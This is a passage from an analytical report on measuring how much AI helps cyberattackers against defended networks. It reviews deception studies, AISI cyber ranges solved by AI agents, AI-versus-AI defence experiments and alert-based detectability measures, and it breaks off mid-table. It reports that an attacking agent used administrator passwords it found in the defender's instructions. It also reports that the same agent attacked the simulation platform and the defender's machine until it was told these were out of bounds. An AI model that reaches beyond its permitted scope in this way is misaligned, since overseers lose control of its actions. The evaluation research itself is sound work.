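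The study took place before AI chatbots were in general use, and their effect on the results is hard to predict. The group with decoys but no warning produced nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers think that people who had no reason to suspect deception kept retrying the exploit and blamed themselves or their tools. An AI might have recognised the decoy, or it might have kept suggesting fixes for an exploit that wasn't broken.

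The study also shows practical problems of running a large trial. The researchers excluded 16 of the 139 participants. Five had been in a first session with faulty data collection, ten had been in a session that started late, and one did not meet the selection criteria. Where possible, everyone in a session belonged to the same group, which made participants less likely to share information across conditions. But it also meant that one bad session could remove a third of a group. Grouping people this way would be even riskier with a live defender, whose performance varies from day to day.

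Because of cost, participants had only one day per network, but more than half said their usual jobs last a week or more. A trial this short favours attackers who work fast and noisily, since working patiently would use up most of the day.

### The Moonraker study

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested a program that interfered with attackers' commands as they typed them. This is a more active defense than a decoy, which has no effect until an attacker touches it. The participants were 59 employees of an American technical company. Few companies can spare dozens of red-teamers, so the researchers recruited people with general computing skills, screened them with a test and taught them the necessary commands in a training video. They told the participants that the session was meant to evaluate the video.

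The task was to steal a list of running programs from another machine on the network. Participants had to find a machine, connect to it, copy a program onto it, schedule the program to run, copy the resulting file back and send it to an outside server. The researchers randomly assigned them to a normal network or to one where the Moonraker software falsified the results of most of these steps:

- Two of the four machines that a participant could find were fakes, and connecting to one appeared to work when it had failed.
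- On a real machine, the first attempt to copy the program delivered a different program under the same name.
- The scheduled program ran five minutes later than the participant had asked.
- The stolen file arrived corrupted, so anyone who didn't open it would send out a useless copy.

Shade and colleagues found that this deception was effective at preventing people from completing the theft. It also left them more confused and surprised than the control group.

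Moonraker reacted to attackers during the attack, which Tularosa's recorded alerts could not do. But it followed preset rules, so it was an automated defense rather than a live defender. It also depended on limiting the attacker's choices. The researchers told participants not to use PowerShell, a powerful Windows command tool, and disabled two ordinary commands for moving and copying files, because Moonraker couldn't falsify their results. Participants also had no internet access on the practice network.

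Those limits would cause a problem in an uplift trial. When a copy command keeps failing, an AI is likely to suggest a different one early on. If the organisers allowed other commands, participants with AI could get around the deception without understanding it, but banning them would remove some of the help that the trial was supposed to measure. A live defender would reduce this problem, because a person can respond to a command that nobody planned for.

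### The GAMBiT experiments

The GAMBiT experiments, described in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), produced much more of the data that a defender would need. Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a separate copy of a company network with about 40 machines. Simulated employees browsed the web, sent emails and transferred files throughout, so the attacker's traffic was mixed with ordinary activity. The researchers recorded network traffic, keystrokes, commands and Suricata alerts, and asked participants every hour what they had been trying to do.

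The experiments tested whether a defender can exploit attackers' errors of judgement. In two of the three rounds, the network contained "triggers", misleading items placed along the likely route of attack. For example, one machine had many accounts with names ending in "-adm" that appeared to have administrator rights but had none. The rational response was to check the accounts' rights before trying to use them. Another trigger was a notes file that offered a password as a shortcut, alongside a slower but more reliable way in.

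According to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, 61 people completed the experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. Participants in the second round, which had no triggers, got further into the network than those in the other two rounds, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They also aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the one workable route to the target, compared with 50% in the third round, where the researchers had placed triggers more prominently. So the triggers seem to have wasted a good deal of the attackers' effort.

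The people who faced triggers also set off more Suricata alerts on one of the early machines. This finding is less certain because the second and third rounds took place months apart, and Beltz and colleagues list an expanded set of Suricata rules among the improvements for the third. Unless the researchers applied the same rules to both rounds, some of the extra alerts may have come from the new rules rather than from noisier attackers. A trial that ran its undefended condition in the autumn and its defended condition in the spring would have the same weakness.

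One trigger, a password-protected decoy file, was associated with fewer alerts, possibly because people who were busy trying to open it sent less suspicious traffic across the network. A live defender might therefore have to choose between keeping an intruder occupied and making them easy to detect.

Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages, even with 16 hours. So few people finish a task like this, or the harder RAND chains, that organisers have to measure partial progress instead of completion.

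Recruitment was hard too. For the second and third rounds, 238 people expressed interest, 73 passed the screening and the skills test, 64 accepted a place in the schedule and 42 finished. Losing a third of the scheduled participants would be a bigger problem with live defenders, because the organisers would have to pay the defenders even when no attacker turned up.

GAMBiT included the beginnings of an automated defender. A language model summarised the Suricata alerts, and a second program used the summaries to estimate which errors of judgement the attacker was prone to. The researchers hope a later version will use these estimates to choose deceptions during an attack. But in the experiments so far, the triggers were fixed in advance, and no program or person responded to what the attackers did.

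### The missing combination

| Experiment | Varied AI help? | What the attackers faced | Response during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND trial | Yes, at random | Offence-only challenges | No defending side |
| Tularosa | No | Decoys for about half of the participants | None |
| Moonraker | No | Software that falsified command results | Automatic, by preset rules |
| GAMBiT | No | Misleading files and accounts, with alerts recorded | None |

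None of these experiments randomly gave AI to some of the attackers and had a live defender oppose them.

Tularosa's four groups would be easy to adapt. Organisers could replace the decoys with a live defender and the warning with AI access. They would then have attackers with and without AI on both defended and undefended networks, and could calculate both uplifts defined in the previous section. But Tularosa had only about 30 people in each group. RAND's trial had difficulty measuring one uplift with larger groups, and comparing two requires even more people.

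## Experiments with AI attackers on undefended and defended networks

In RAND's follow-up test, an AI agent did the hacking without a human participant, as in many other tests of AI hacking. Evaluators connect an agent to a practice network, give it a goal and record how far it gets. Running the same agent with and without a defender shows how the defender affects the attack, but not how much AI helps a human attacker.

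The results are still relevant to uplift because some people will hand the whole job to an agent. Their success rate on an undefended network, a₁, should be close to the agent's own, and the agent's success rate against a defender is an estimate of a₁s₁. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a rough value for s₁, the AI user's chance of surviving the defender. Defended uplift also depends on a₀ and s₀, the same quantities for people without AI, which can't be measured by testing agents alone.

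### Two AISI ranges without a live defender

AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", which has no defenders. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. On a monitored network, however, the extra activity would give the defender more to notice.

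A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI had said in April that its future work would include ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

Zero Energy, which AISI published on 1 December, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the security design. The company's corporate, management and research networks each have a separate installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to which machines. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and internal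 traffic is signed or encrypted. Endpoint protection runs automatically, but there is no live defender.

The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login for the network. AISI gave them no guidance beyond their objective, which was to recover the password hash of the research network's built-in administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

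| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur says an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

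These times suggest that the defenders' working hours would have mattered. A 15.4-hour attack that began at 5 p.m. would finish before 8:30 the next morning, possibly before a company without a night shift had read any alerts. A SOC staffed overnight would have had those 15 hours to respond.

Some features of the test made the attack easier than it should have been. A configuration error in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and bypass the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. These included Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system. The software patches dated from before September 2026.

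The router fault would matter even more on a defended network, because breaking into the outer machines gives a defender the first chance to notice an attacker, and the models could skip that step. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

In other ways, Zero Energy may have been harder than a typical company network. It had no real users to reuse passwords or click on malicious links, and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. The models also had no internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. In a trial that used the public versions, most participants would have the safeguards on.

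The NCSC's Peter Haigh, who warned that the result was not evidence that AI could evade a capable security team, also said it was not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, Infosecurity Magazine reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. These views are compatible, since many companies have no capable security team. AISI didn't test the models against a security team, so the result can't show whether one would have stopped them.

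"Hardened" also means different things to different evaluators. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reported that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had beaten a network that AISI called hardened.

### AI defenders in three positions

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without live defenders. The attacker was an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was another agent, using either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines. The defender checked system logs and network traffic at regular intervals, and could then add firewall rules, kill programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys.

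The first experiments used MHBench, an open-source platform for building practice networks, and each session lasted 60 minutes. One network had 6 machines and the other had 30. The researchers tried three ways of placing the defender:

- One agent sat on a single machine that they expected to be on the attacker's route.
- A separate agent sat on every machine and secured only that machine, without coordinating with the others.
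- One central agent had administrator access to every machine.

The results with Opus 4.6 defending were:

| Network | Defender's position | Flags captured | Time to first flag | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | No defender | 6 of 6 | 29 min | – |
| | One web server | 4 of 6 | 53 min | $10.39 |
| | Every machine | 0 of 6 | – | $11 |
| | Central | 0 of 6 | – | $2.81 |
| 30 machines | No defender | 20 of 30 | 22 min | – |
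| | One web server | 18 of 30 | 34 min | $2.10 |
| | One database server | 20 of 30 | 26 min | $2.30 |
| | One employee's machine | 21 of 30 | 23 min | $1.85 |
| | Every machine | 0 of 30 | – | $63 |
| | Central | 0 of 30 | – | $1.31 |

With alias2-mini defending, the attacker captured the same number of flags in every row except one. It got 20 flags instead of 21 when the defender was on the employee's machine.

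A defender on a single machine achieved little, because the attacker bypassed it. On the small network, the defending agent secured its web server within five minutes, but the attacker broke into a second web server with the same flaw. It found login keys there and used them to reach all four databases, where a default password gave it full control. The large network had ten web servers with the same flaw, so defending one left the other nine vulnerable.

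Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give each defender a "defence success" score, the percentage of flags that the attacker failed to capture. This makes the weak defenders look better than they were. The agent on the database server scored 33%, but the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags in that run, the same number as with no defender. A fairer score would be the percentage drop in captured flags compared with the undefended run. On the large network, the three single-machine defenders would then score 10%, 0% and −5%.

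The times to the first flag are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When alias2-mini defended the database server, the attacker needed 51 minutes to capture its first flag, compared with 22 minutes with no defender. The attacker never reached the part of the network containing the databases, so the defender probably didn't cause the delay. If chance can delay the first flag by half an hour in a 60-minute session, losing two flags on either network could also be chance.

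### Servers that nobody could reach

The defenders who covered every machine stopped the attacker completely, on both networks and with both models. On the large network, they did this by setting each machine's firewall to drop incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable before the attacker could establish itself. A real company that did this would also have cut off its customers and staff.

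At least one defender did this by accident. The agent on the large network's web server blocked all traffic before adding the exceptions it needed, which locked it out. The attacker also lost access to that server and to one employee's machine it would have reached from there, which accounts for the two missing flags.

The study scored these sessions only on flags, so a defender was not penalized for shutting the network down. Such a defender would make an uplift trial pointless, because if no attacker can reach a server, the survival chance is zero with or without AI, and defended uplift is zero however good the AI is.

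Much of this defence also took place before there was an intruder. The central agent secured all six machines on the small network within three minutes, whereas the unopposed attacker had taken 29 minutes to capture a flag. The experiment therefore tested a hardened target more than a live defender who notices an attack and reacts. Organisers could separate these effects by adding a third condition in which the defender secures the network and leaves before the attack.

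The same problem affects the comparison between the two defending models. Any two defenders that block all the traffic will get the same result, so the small model's tie with the large one may not be the encouraging sign that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present it as.

### Two professional exercises

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two private exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs training simulations for governments, armed forces and businesses. They counted the machines that the attacker took over completely. The defender had a map of the network, the administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools, and it started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker knew only the network's external-facing addresses.

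One exercise simulated a technology company. The other simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own network. The table shows every session, with both times counted from the attacker's start:

| Exercise | Defender | Session length | Machines taken over | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 | – | – |
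| | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 | – | – |
| | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 | About 2 h | Never |
| | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 | About 20 min | Never |
| Two organisations | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 | – | – |
| | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 | – | – |
| | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 of 15 | – | – |
| | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 (one or more outside the original 15) | – | – |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 | 32 min | 48 min |
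| | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 | Never | Never |

At the technology company, the unopposed attacker got everywhere using default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software flaws. The Opus 4.6 defender changed all the passwords in the company's central login system and blocked the attacker's address after thousands of failed logins. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those, searched the records and found the defender's password-change commands, which included a new administrator password in plain text.

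Here the defender gave the attacker a new option, which is the main exception to treating success against a passive target as an upper bound. The defence probably still helped overall, because the attacker had to look for a password that it could otherwise have used directly.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the defender tripled the time to compromise and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. Both figures compare the defended session with the undefended session in which the attacker did better. After some workstations crashed in the other undefended session, the attacker ended with 6 machines, the same number as in the defended session. The reduction might therefore be due to the attacker's bad luck in the defended session rather than good defence.

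The slowdown is also less clear than it looks, because 12 hours is the length of the whole session. The attacker had copied the password hashes of every account in the central login system after about four and a half hours. In the session with alias2-mini, it reached that point after 1 hour and 44 minutes. This suggests that Opus 4.6 delayed the attack, but one session with each model isn't enough to tell by how much.

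In the exercise with two organisations, Opus 4.6 defended much better. It used its 30 minutes to remove malware that the exercise designers had planted and to add 17 firewall rules. The attacker's scans then set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. Within 16 minutes of recognising the attack, the defender had blocked the attacker's address on both outer firewalls and the mail servers. The attacker spent six more hours trying to disguise its address and find another way in, without success.

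The headline result compares very different amounts of attack time. The attacker took over 16 machines in about 48 hours across several undefended sessions, and none in the defended session, which lasted less than 7 hours. It is fairer to compare the defended session with the first undefended one, in which the attacker took over 3 machines in about 4 hours.

The defender may not have caused even that difference. When alias2-mini defended the same exercise, it put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the organisations' firewalls. It also watched the internal network while the attack was happening on the public-facing one, so it never noticed the attacker. The attacker still failed to take over a single machine, because the passwords were strong and the servers limited repeated logins. This ineffective defender therefore got the same score as one that carried out a complete response,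 and without the logs, organisers could easily have counted this as a second successful defence.

### Detection without containment

The alias2-mini session at the technology company shows that early detection can be of little use. The agent noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 had taken about 2 hours on the same network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this ten times faster, but their times make it about six. Opus 4.6 had also missed backdoors left by an earlier, simulated intrusion, and alias2-mini removed them.

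The defending agent's measures did not stop the attack. It blocked the suspicious addresses on two machines, but it never reset the passwords the attacker was using, and it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. It started 66 parallel agents, and most of their work was unrelated to the attacker's route. After four hours, one of them turned off password logins on the defender's own machine without setting up another way to log in, so the defender could do nothing for the rest of the session. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as in the attacker's more successful undefended session.

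A trial that recorded only time to detection would rank this defence as the best of the four. Time to containment gives a more sensible ranking, because only one of the four defenders contained the attacker, and in that case the attacker got nothing. The survival chance depends on containment, since a detected attacker can continue for as long as its passwords work.

A human SOC could fail in the same way, but organisers who use AI defenders should also expect some failures that are less typical of people. An experienced analyst, for example, would probably not have put the firewall rules on their own laptop.

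### How much the comparison can support

The biggest weakness of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is its small number of sessions. In the professional exercises, each defended result comes from one session, and on MHBench the researchers report one result for each arrangement. If an attacker has an even chance of taking over at least one machine, half of sessions will end with no machines taken over. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that defenders vary from run to run and that evaluators should use statistics instead of single runs, but their abstract still presents the reductions as results.

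The central defender cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session, so more repetitions would be affordable, at least on the smaller networks. The low price is one attraction of using AI agents as standard defenders in trials with people.

The attacker was also unusually easy to detect. Its instructions were to work patiently, limit the rate of its scans and password guesses, and stop if it saw signs of detection, but it scanned and guessed so much that it produced thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues admit that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they are. A newer model might not be much quieter. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

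Organisers of an uplift trial can't make an AI stealthy by telling it to be, and a novice who relies on it may believe that it is. To find out how stealthy the AI actually is, the organisers would have to measure the alerts it triggers.

The 30-minute head start is partly realistic, since a company has usually had years to secure its network before an attack. But most of its staff can't change every password and rewrite every firewall rule in half an hour without asking anyone. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the head start critical to successfully defending the two organisations. In a trial with people, 30 minutes of preparation might change the result more than the defender's actions during the attack, so organisers should at least vary the preparation time.

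A further claim is that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because attackers and defenders will both improve as models do. This would solve AISI's problem of ranges that no longer separate strong models, but the experiments don't test it. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended session, so the experiments can't show whether a defended range separates attacking models. A range can't separate attackers if they all score zero or all score 100%. If the defender improves each year, scores from different years also aren't comparable unless evaluators keep an old defender for reference.

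Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also have an interest in the results, though they declare no competing interests. Six of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes alias2-mini and the software running both agents. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional exercises. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the same tests to advertise the technology, which it calls "a military-grade asset".

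To their credit, the researchers report the defenders' failures in detail, and most of the problems above are visible only because they published every session. The company's advertisement also mentions a mistake by the defending agent. The researchers' commercial interest shows more in how they interpret the results. They conclude that small models which companies run themselves can mount "competent defenses", although alias2-mini made no measurable difference in either professional exercise.

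Some of the researchers' practical difficulties would affect any organiser who puts an AI attacker and an AI defender on the same range. In one session, the two agents shared a management machine. The attacker found the administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past all of the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. When defenders blocked the attacker, it also started attacking the platform that ran the simulation and the defender's own machine, until the researchers told it that these were out of bounds. A human participant who relies on an AI agent could break a trial's rules in the same way without noticing.

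### Defending a network that has to keep working

Two of the same researchers had worked on an earlier experiment, reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025), in which a team did lose points whenever its services stopped working. The experiment consisted of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice. In each 15-minute match, two teams of AI agents received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

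There were 46 teams over the 23 matches. Whether defence looked easier than attack depended on what counted as a successful defence:

| What counts as success | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: patching at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: patching a flaw and keeping every service available | 23.9% |
| Defence: the same, and keeping the opponent out throughout | 15.2% |

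Only the first defensive measure differs significantly from the attackers' success rate.

The fall from 54.3% to 23.9% means that 14 of the 25 defenders who patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Availability decided most of the other 11, and captured flags decided only 3.

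The contest had no undefended condition, so it can't show how many attacks the defenders prevented. Even under the strictest measure, a defender gets credit when the opponent never found a flaw. People also had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes is too short for most intrusions. Nobody can repeat the experiment in the same form, because Hack The Box closed the contest platform in June 2025.

Even so, its scoring is a better model for a trial than counting flags alone. The MHBench defenders who made every server on the large network unreachable stopped every attack, but they would have scored zero on the contest's second measure. Organisers could run similar automated checks throughout a trial and report how often the defender stopped the attacker while the company's website and email kept working.

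An availability rule would probably also change the measured uplift, because it slows defenders down. A defender who may disconnect any machine immediately can contain an intruder much faster than one who must first check what the machine does or get permission from its users. In the invented example of a fast AI, slowing the defender's average containment from 10 minutes to 2 hours raises the uplift from almost nothing to 53 points. Two trials with the same defenders, attackers and AI could therefore reach very different results if only one let defenders disconnect machines without these checks.

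## Measuring how detectable an AI-assisted intrusion is

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could explain why each defence worked or failed because they had kept detailed logs. Organisers who can't afford a live defender can also keep detailed logs and use them afterwards to estimate how easily a defender would have noticed each attacker. These estimates would show whether AI makes attackers easier to detect, and so whether the uplift on an unwatched network is likely to shrink on a watched one. But researchers can measure detectability in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which group appears easier to detect.

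### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per run | Every alert an attacker sets off, from the first action to the last | How far the attacker got |
| Alerts per step of progress | Alerts divided by steps completed | One serious alert among many trivial ones |
| Share of steps that raised an alert | Completed steps with at least one alert, divided by all completed steps | Failed attempts, and how long the alert took to arrive |
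| Time to detection | Time from the attacker's first action until a defender recognises the intrusion | How much the attacker had done by then |
| Progress before detection | Steps completed by the time a defender recognises the intrusion | Whether the defender could then contain it |
| Reconstruction | Share of the attacker's steps, machines and accounts that analysts identify correctly | How late they worked it out |

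The last three measures need analysts. Software can count alerts, but a person has to judge when a defender would have recognised the intrusion and how much of it they would have understood.

Counting alerts per run gives better scores to participants who give up, because someone who attempts nothing raises no alerts. In the Tularosa study, the group that raised the fewest alerts for one exploit had also made the least progress.

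Dividing each participant's alerts by the steps they completed fixes this, but anyone who completes no steps then has no score, and leaving them out can bias the comparison. RAND found that AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. If AI gets weak participants through the first step, they count in the AI group's average, while equally weak participants without AI are left out of theirs. The AI group could then look noisier even if AI changed nobody's noise. Organisers can avoid this by dividing a group's total alerts by its total completed steps, although a few very noisy participants may dominate the result.

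The share of steps that raised an alert leaves out failed attempts. When an AI gives wrong advice, those attempts may trigger most of the alerts, so organisers should also count alerts from failed attempts.

An average time to detection has to leave out attackers who were never detected, because they have no detection time, and this makes the defence look faster than it was. It is better to report the share of all attackers detected within one hour, within two hours and so on.

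Reconstruction matters because defenders can't remove an attacker from machines and accounts they don't know about. The alias2-mini agent at the technology company noticed the attacker early but left the attacker's passwords working, so it would score well on time to detection and probably badly on reconstruction.

### When the measures disagree

In a hypothetical example, an attacker without AI completes 4 steps in 4 hours and sets off 20 alerts, while an attacker with AI completes 12 steps in 1 hour and sets off 36 alerts. Steps and alerts are evenly spaced, and an analyst recognises each intrusion 30 minutes after its tenth alert.

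| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per run | 20 | 36 |
| Alerts per step | 5 | 3 |
| Time to detection | 2 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Steps completed before detection | 2 | 9 |

The attacker with AI raises more alerts in total but fewer per step, and the analyst detects the attacker sooner. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report either that AI made the attacker easier to detect or that it made them stealthier.

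A company would probably care most about the last row, where the attacker with AI does much better. The analyst took half an hour to investigate in both cases, and in that time the faster attacker completed six more steps.

Progress before detection seems the best main measure for an uplift trial because it takes account of both noise and speed, and is close to what a defender wants to prevent. It can't distinguish a participant the analyst caught at once from one who never got anywhere, so organisers should report it beside each participant's total progress. They should also choose the main measure before the trial starts, because with six to choose from, they could otherwise pick the one that gave the most striking result.

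### What an alert count depends on

An alert appears when recorded activity matches a rule, so the number of alerts depends on the rules as well as the attacker. Suppose people with AI guess 50 passwords a minute and people without it guess 5. A rule that raises an alert after 10 failed logins in a minute would flag only the group with AI, while a rule set at 100 would flag neither group.

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested AI agents that choose the settings of Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial EDR product. Their practice network had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial program that carries out authorised attacks automatically.

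The researchers ran four pairs of trials. Each pair began with a baseline attack, before either agent had chosen any settings. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then picked settings, and NodeZero attacked again. This continued until the agent had nothing left to propose. A second agent, using a small security model from Cisco, repeated this process from the same baseline. There were 20 attacks over nine days. No live defender took part, since the agents only changed settings between attacks, but Defender blocked some actions automatically.

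Prinos and Brush analysed about 2,388 actions by the attacker and 207,000 Defender alerts, or roughly 87 alerts per action. That ratio is a poor measure of how noisy NodeZero was, because they found several problems with the product's records.

**False alarms.** One rule, meant to stop programs from stealing passwords out of memory, may have caught almost none of NodeZero's 370 attempts to do so. It fired 55 times, which would be 15% of the attempts if each firing had caught one, but an ordinary Windows service set off 38 of the firings and software from Microsoft's cloud service set off another 4. The exact share of false alarms is uncertain because Prinos and Brush write in one passage that the rule fired "predominantly" on harmless activity and in another, with different percentages, that it did so "entirely".

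For rules like this one, Defender merges repeated events, recording each program process at most once an hour with the time of the first occurrence. A second rule, against running commands remotely, fired 47 times for 66 attempts, but merging may have hidden some of the attempts it caught. Merging can also make a fast attacker look quieter, because repeating an action within one hour may leave only one record, while spreading the repetitions over an afternoon may leave one every hour.

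**The recorded times were unreliable.** Neither rule had a recorded block within 60 seconds of a matching NodeZero action, and the median gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. In the invented example, the attacker with AI completes a step every 5 minutes, so an error of that size could change the number of steps they complete before detection by about two to five.

Prinos and Brush checked Defender's log against the one NodeZero keeps. They found 15 cases in which something had stopped NodeZero's code from running, and 2 of them were missing from Defender's log. They report this as 13% of interventions missing, but two cases are too few to support a precise percentage.

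The researchers also calculated the share of events that Defender detected, which was between 86% and 100% in the baseline and final attacks. This differs from the share of steps that raised an alert because the denominator is events rather than the attacker's steps. Those attacks had between 560 and 4,260 events each, while NodeZero took only about 2,388 actions in the whole study, so most of the events can't have been separate actions by the attacker. If many of them came from Defender's own records, a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. In a trial with people, organisers should define the steps from a record of what participants did, such as their commands, and then look for matching alerts.

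### Products that change during a study

Defender's automatic response was even harder to interpret. It can restrict a user account that seems to be under an attacker's control, and then logs each action it blocks. During the baseline attack on 18 May, it logged 111 blocks. Two days later, with the same network and settings, it logged 991. It also logged kinds of block that had not appeared before.

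The researchers' earlier attacks may have caused part of this increase. Alerts from previous runs accumulated and raised the machines' risk scores, which made Defender respond more aggressively. In early runs it restricted accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero so thoroughly that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. After the second pair of trials, Prinos and Brush cleared old alerts and reset the risk scores before each run.

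This lowered the number of blocks in the later baselines but did not make it stable. In the fourth pair, the Cisco agent's only decision was to leave one protection off, which was already the default, yet the number of blocks rose from 71 in the baseline attack to 924 in the next one. NodeZero's route varies between attacks, which may explain part of the rise. Nearly all the blocks in the study also involved a single user account, so Defender may have restricted that account once and then blocked hundreds of attempts by NodeZero to keep using it.

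Defender's automatic response made almost all of the blocks. The rules that the agents under test had turned on accounted for 1.8% of blocks in the trials with Claude and 0.7% in those with the Cisco model. The total alone would therefore overstate how many blocks were due to the agents.

An uplift trial could go wrong in the same way. If most of the participants without AI were tested on 18 May and most of those with AI on 20 May, the AI group might appear nine times as likely to trigger a block. Organisers can prevent this by testing equal numbers from both groups each day and resetting the product between participants. The reset requires some manual work; Prinos and Brush had to release restricted user accounts by hand.

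The study has some limits as evidence about AI-assisted attackers. It tested one security product on one network, and the only attacker was a program, NodeZero, rather than a person using a chatbot. Both researchers also work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero and benefits if readers conclude that security products miss attacks. But the problems with the records would affect anyone who used the same product to compare two groups of people.

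### Ordinary traffic and false alarms

An attacker who raises 36 alerts is obvious on a practice network with no other alerts, but in a real company those alerts would be mixed in with many others. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which SOC analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about 2 to 13 a day, were associated with true attacks.

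The background also changes over time. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts in SOCs rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. Although the article is about companies' own adoption of AI, not AI attackers, it suggests that a realistic background recorded in February would have been out of date by summer.

Companies reduce false alarms by adjusting their rules. Microsoft recommends starting each new rule in a record-only mode, monitoring it for 30 days and adding exceptions for the company's own software before letting it block anything. A practice network built for a one-week trial has no such history, so its rules may raise false alarms that a real company would have removed. The organisers can at least run the network for a few days with simulated employees and no attacker to count the alerts that appear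 without an attack. They could then use the same simulated activity for every participant.

Missing rules cause the opposite error. Virkud and colleagues found that the rule sets of three EDR products covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If an AI happens to suggest more techniques that the rules don't cover, its users will set off fewer alerts than the control group, though an experienced analyst might still notice their activity in the logs. With a different rule set, the AI group could set off more alerts than the control group.

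Even good detection rules usually describe only one piece of an attack. Shen and colleagues analysed 16,400 detection results from 37 security companies and concluded that products need to connect alerts across a whole attack before they can respond effectively. A participant might trigger an alert at every step without any analyst connecting them. This is a good reason to measure whether analysts can reconstruct the attack, as well as how many alerts it triggers.

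### How noisy AI attackers seem to be

There is much less published evidence on how easily AI attackers can be detected than on how often they succeed. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online wiki, the NCSC's view in about March 2026 was that AI attacks generated noticeable security alerts and were relatively easy to detect. At that time, no public model had completed all 32 steps of the attack that AISI uses as a test.

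The NCSC is well placed to judge, but the wiki is a second-hand source and the statement is old for this field. The statement also doesn't compare AI attackers with human ones. A novice who scans the whole network by hand is easy to detect too, and if AI users are no noisier than that novice, their noise won't reduce the uplift.

Detectability also depends on the tools defenders use. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which announced a joint article with the NCSC, lists better threat detection and investigation among the ways AI could help defenders. Better detection would make the same intrusion easier to notice.

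Irregular gives more recent figures. Its Atomic Challenges are short, separate tasks in three groups, one of which is called Evasion. The scores below are average success rates, except for FrontierCyber, where they are the share of challenges solved:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
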